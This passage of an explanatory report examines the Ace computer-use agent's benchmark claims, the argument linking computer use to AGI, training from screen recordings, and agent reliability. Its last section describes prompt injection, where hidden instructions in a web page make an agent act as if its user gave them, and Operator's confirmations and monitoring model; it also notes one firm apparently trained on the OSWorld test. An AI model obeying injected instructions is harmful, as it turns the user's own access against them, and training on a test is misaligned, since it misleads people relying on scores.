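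This weakens the claim about how far Ace was ahead of general-purpose models, because General Agents knew exactly how to prompt its own model but had to guess how to prompt the others. It doesn't affect Ace's own score of 77.56 percent, which is still far above 50 percent. Anderson reported no new result for Operator, so Ace's published 13-point lead over it is unchanged, though Operator may not have had the best possible prompt.

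Ace may have had another advantage. It learned from staff recordings, and the test also came from recordings of people working on a computer, so the two may have covered similar programs. Such overlap can help. After Zhang and colleagues added training examples from the image editor Photoshop, their model's accuracy on a separate Photoshop test rose from 68.1 to 74.8 percent. In its description of Showdown-clicks, General Agents doesn't report how much the test's programs overlapped with those in Ace's training.

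Ace's lead, whatever its true size, didn't last. H Company later reported a score of 77.6 percent for its Holo2-30B-A3B, level with ace-control-medium. It also reported 72.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, the successor to the Claude model that General Agents had tested.

### The missing test of whole tasks

General Agents announced that Ace outperformed other models on "our suite of computer use tasks", but its accuracy chart showed only left clicks. The company described Showdown as a suite of offline and online tests, and the click test is one of the offline ones. On Hacker News, someone asked Ozair how Ace did on WebVoyager, WebArena and OSWorld, which score an agent on whether it completes a whole task. Nobody answered in the thread, and no such score for Ace is known, either from the launch or since. OpenAI had published results on all three for Operator's model.

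Part of the reason may be that tests of several steps are harder to run than tests of single actions. Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite*, a collection of tests for computer-use agents, puts OSWorld in the first group and Showdown-clicks in the second. Tests of several steps need a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which the agent can act. This would have been a modest obstacle for a company whose product operated computers.

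It is also unclear which model the scores describe. The click results are for models called ace-control, while the client library's example runs one called ace-small. The names suggest that General Agents trained separate models for single instructions and for whole tasks. If so, the published accuracy is for a different, though closely related, model from the one a user would have asked to book a trip.

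The lack of a whole-task score matters because a click score is a poor predictor of how many tasks an agent can complete. H Company's Holo1.5-7B and Holo2-8B score almost the same on Showdown-clicks, at 72.1 and 72.5 percent, but Holo1.5-7B completes 6.4 percent of OSWorld's tasks and Holo2-8B completes 39.9 percent. An agent that clicked as well as Ace could have had a completion rate as low as Holo1.5-7B's or as high as Holo2-8B's.

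## What has Ozair said about AGI, and does the case for computer-use agents hold up?

Searches of X, Hacker News, podcasts, talks and his company's pages found no AGI forecast by Ozair, no definition of AGI, no statement that agents are the route to it, and no comment on the risks of AI. He may have discussed these topics somewhere, and his apparent silence isn't evidence of a long timeline, a short one or a lack of concern.

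Ozair's answers in the Hacker News thread that huerne started in April 2025 are about the product. The nearest thing to an interview is a video about Ace by the YouTuber Matthew Berman, who contacted Ozair on Twitter to ask for access. Video Highlight's *The Fastest "Computer Control" Agent I've Ever Seen* appears to be an automatic summary of the video, and it spells Ozair's name "Seril Oer". It has no quotations from him, but it includes a suggestion, apparently Berman's, that Apple could train a model on its users' behaviour as General Agents had done with its staff's.

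General Agents used grander language than its founder did. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2025) described a laboratory "exploring the frontiers of autonomous intelligence", but didn't use the term AGI or give a date for it. The advertisement appeared on a job site on 31 October 2025, months after the reported sale to Prometheus, and still said the company was building Ace. Job sites often repost old advertisements, so this is weak evidence that the work continued. The phrase "artificial general engineer", also reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*, is Prometheus's, not Ozair's.

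### The argument from computer use to AGI

David Luan made the full argument before Ace existed. He ran engineering at OpenAI and led Google's work on large language models before co-founding Adept, a start-up that built agents for office work. In a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he defined AGI as "a model that can do anything a human can do on a computer". Adept had published nearly the same definition in September 2022, when it released ACT-1, a model for operating a web browser. Luan disliked definitions based on outperforming people at valuable work, because they presuppose what role people will have.

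The case has four steps, and Ozair and his company stated only some of them:

1. **One interface reaches nearly all software.** Luan compared a screen-using agent to a humanoid robot, which can work in places built for people without anyone rebuilding them. Ozair made a narrower claim, that Ace was "uniquely designed" to learn programs it had never seen.
2. **Demonstrations are easy to record.** Ozair said this himself when he explained that staff "simply record" their screens and input. Luan also counted human computer use as a source of training data.
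3. **Accuracy grows with training.** General Agents predicted this on its product page. Ozair doesn't seem to have made the prediction separately under his own name.
4. **An agent that can do anything a person can do at a computer is generally intelligent.** This is Luan's definition. Neither Ozair nor General Agents appears to have adopted it.

General Agents' aim of ending "digital labor" is close to Luan's definition, but the company could achieve it without meeting that definition. A machine could take over most form-filling and still be unable to design a bridge or find the flaw in a contract, which people also do on computers.

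Luan's definition is also easy to misread as a claim about interfaces. An agent that can operate every program has the same controls as an engineer, an accountant and a novelist, but to meet the definition it must also be able to do what they do with those controls. The first three steps are mainly about access and training, so someone can accept all of them and still expect AGI to take a long time.

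### Learning from recordings

Ozair left open whether a model trained on recordings would take the most efficient route through a task, and it may not. Suppose 70 percent of the recordings show someone opening a menu and clicking four times, and 30 percent show a keyboard shortcut. A model that fits the recordings perfectly gives the menu a probability of 0.7, so if it always picks the most likely action, it never uses the shortcut.

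This would have been a small problem for Ace, because it made four clicks in about two seconds. Tasks that the demonstrators did badly are a more serious problem. Training a model on more recordings of people making mediocre spreadsheets makes it more reliable at producing mediocre spreadsheets, and the training method doesn't reward it for making better ones.

Luan defended behaviour cloning on the grounds that it saves an enormous amount of work. He recalled a debate with a Berkeley professor who thought AGI would require reproducing all the computation that went into evolution. Luan replied that a model could start by copying what people already know, as language models do with text. He considered reinforcement learning from scratch a terrible way to reach AGI quickly, but said progress would now come from combining cloning with the lessons of reinforcement learning. His argument therefore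 supports starting with recordings, but it doesn't show that recordings alone would produce a general agent.

The other difficulty was getting enough data. General Agents relied on staff to make recordings. The internet already holds a vast amount of screen video, such as software tutorials, but these videos rarely include a log of the mouse and keyboard. Standard Intelligence, a company that develops computer-use models, worked around the missing logs for its model FDM-1, which team member nee1r (2026) announced on Hacker News on 23 February 2026.

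As Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* explains, the company first trained an inverse dynamics model, which works out what action someone took from the video. This is easier than choosing an action, because the model can look at what happened afterwards:

inverse dynamics: p(action | frames before and after)

agent: π(action | frames so far)

If a menu drops down between two frames, someone probably clicked on its title. The inverse dynamics model can infer millions of such actions, and the agent then learns from the recordings with those actions added, much as Ace learned from staff recordings. The model can't always tell which action was taken, since a menu command and a keyboard shortcut can have the same visible result, but the method removes the need to pay someone for every hour of data.

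FDM-1 learned from part of a collection of 11 million hours, or about 5,500 years of full-time work. If Ace's million training tasks took a minute each, the whole collection is about 660 times as large as Ace's training data. FDM-1 can also take in almost two hours of video at 30 frames per second using a million tokens (the units in which the model processes data), or about five tokens per frame. That gives it a record of what it did an hour ago, whereas the published example for Ace sent the model only the latest screenshot.

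Standard Intelligence reports that FDM-1 can explore complex websites, perform sequences of operations in engineering-design software and drive a real car. In the Hacker News discussion, nee1r said the model drove with the arrow keys. These demonstrations support the idea that one model can learn very different kinds of control from video, but they are weaker evidence about whether it could finish a week of an engineer's work.

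Standard Intelligence is more explicit about AGI than General Agents was. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, it announced $75 million in new funding, described its long-term mission as "building aligned AGI", and said FDM-1 had made computing power, instead of data, the limit on computer use. If so, General Agents' prediction about training resources is much more likely to come true, because its successors can keep adding data beyond what a staff would have time to record.

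The essay *Computer Use*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that models have nearly exhausted public internet data and that agents using computers could generate the next supply of comparable size. FDM-1 suggests that the existing supply was larger than it looked, since a method for labelling actions turned old video into training data. But agents that practise on their own can also discover things that recordings of people don't contain.

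### Does an agent need the screen?

Luan argued that almost nothing people want to do on a computer can be done entirely through APIs, which are connections built for other programs. This is plausible, because if nine in ten steps have an API, only about 12 percent of 20-step tasks can run on APIs from start to finish.

The same arithmetic is also an argument against relying on the screen. In those tasks, an agent that could use both the screen and code would need the screen for only two steps in 20. It could do the rest by running code or typing commands, which is often faster and doesn't depend on clicking a small button accurately. For example, one command can rename 500 files that would take hours to rename by clicking.

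Developers have moved in this direction. The builder of *Mirador*, an agent for the Mac, combined a small model for finding things on the screen with GPT-5 for reasoning, and thought the most interesting part was using the command line "whenever possible". OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator. Isa Fulford, who worked on it, told Sequoia Capital that the agent has a fast text browser for finding and reading information as well as a visual browser.

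The screen is therefore most valuable as a fallback for software that agents can't use any other way. Agents still need that fallback, because one step without an API is enough to stop an agent that can't click. But Ace's specialty, fast and accurate clicking, becomes a smaller part of what a general agent needs. An agent that can click would be most useful for programs like the in-house finance software that a Hacker News user asked Ozair about, since the owner of an old program may never build another way for agents to use it.

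### General models caught up

OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete whole tasks, which is a better test of the case for computer-use agents than any count of correct clicks. In one example that OpenAI published, the user has saved the first week's slides from a Python course and wants the agent to download the other weeks' slides into the same folder without changing the file names. The agent has to find the right files on the page and save them in the right place.

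OpenAI's agent completed 38.1 percent of OSWorld's tasks in January 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a later version that corrected faulty tasks. The 48-point difference therefore reflects changes to the test as well as better agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified in September 2025, so the failure rate on that version fell from 38.6 to 14.0 percent in about 11 months.

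Both Claude models are general-purpose systems that also write, program and answer questions. Their progress supports the claim that an AI can learn to use software through the interface made for people, but it also suggests that this doesn't require a company devoted to recording people at their desks.

OpenAI's history suggests why general models did well. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT agent, traced the project to about 2017, and its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*, the largest change since then was that the new agent started from a large model trained on huge amounts of data, while the early work started from scratch. Such a model has learned what an invoice is before it first operates an accounting program, but an agent trained only on clicks has to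 learn this from the clicks.

AI companies also train their models on computer tasks, so computer use may not have emerged from general intelligence alone. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, raised a broader form of this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that companies wouldn't need to build in skills one at a time, such as making PowerPoint slides, if models were about to learn new jobs as people do. He acknowledged the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

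The reply gives a reason for a company to teach its model PowerPoint, but that reason doesn't apply to a program that only one finance firm uses. The most telling test of generality would be how well an agent handles such a program when it first encounters it. OSWorld can't test this because most of its software is well known. High scores are even harder to interpret when an agent has trained on the benchmark itself. A start-up called AGI, Inc. reached 76.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified in October 2025, above the human baseline, but it appears to have trained on the test.

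### How long until agents are reliable?

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, gave the best-known argument for patience. In a 17 October interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he spoke of a "decade of agents" and said that current models had cognitive deficits that would take years to fix. He used the example of self-driving cars, where a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first "nine", and each further nine (99 percent, then 99.9 percent) takes about as much work as the first. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

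Long tasks need those nines of reliability because errors compound. An agent that can't recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 90 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent reliable.

By this measure, 86 percent on OSWorld-Verified falls short of the first nine, which is 90 percent. If failures kept falling at the rate they did between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, the score would reach 99 percent around the start of 2029 and 99.9 percent about two years later. This extrapolates from only two data points, and errors in the benchmark may stop any agent from reaching those scores. Still, it shows how agents can improve rapidly on a test and remain years away from working without anyone checking them.

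Karpathy later changed his view of agents, so the interview is a poor guide to what he thinks now. Standard Intelligence, the company that most directly continues Ace's approach, also names him among its angel investors and advisers. His point about nines doesn't depend on his forecast, and Luan had made a similar one. Adept wanted its agents to take on broader instructions over time, but only if they kept what Luan called an "insanely high reliability standard", because customers wouldn't use them otherwise.

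In a 2025 talk, Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at Amazon's AGI laboratory in San Francisco, questioned whether better clicking would be enough to make agents reliable. According to the summary in AI Engineer's *Useful General Intelligence* (2025), reliable agents also need environments they share with people, actions that people can control, and interactions that help people think. An agent could click perfectly and still book the wrong trip because it never found out what the traveller cared about.

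*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes much faster progress, with AI taking over most AI research during 2027. Ozair has no forecast to compare with it. Automating research also needn't involve much computer use in Ace's sense, because an AI researcher can do most of the job by writing and running code. AI could therefore transform research while agents still struggle with an old payroll program, so a year of slow progress in computer use would be weak evidence of a long AGI timeline.

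### What can go wrong on your own computer

An agent running on a person's own machine can usually reach whatever they have open, including email, saved logins and private files. It can make ordinary mistakes, such as sending a half-written message or deleting the wrong folder. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Ace's speed would have made supervision harder. It took about half a second per action, so a user who needed two seconds to notice a mistake would have been roughly four actions behind.

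OpenAI described several safeguards for Operator. The agent asked before placing an order or sending an email, declined some higher-risk tasks, such as bank transactions, and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites, such as email. A second model monitored the screen and could pause the agent if something looked suspicious. Operator used a browser on OpenAI's computers, which kept it away from files on the user's own machine, but a mistake in an online account could still do damage.

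The public record on Ace contains a warning that it makes mistakes, some examples of them, and the 25-action limit in the sample code for developers. There is no known published equivalent of Operator's confirmations or monitoring. The Ace application may have had protections that General Agents didn't describe, but a customer comparing the two products in April 2025 would have found much less information about the protections in Ace, which had access to more of the user's computer.

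Safeguards also make the benchmark scores harder to interpret. For the Python-course task, OpenAI's prompt gave the agent the computer's password and told it that it had full authority. That makes sense on a disposable test machine with nobody there to answer questions. On a real computer, an agent that asks before sending or deleting anything will be slower, and its results will depend partly on whether the user reads its requests before approving them.
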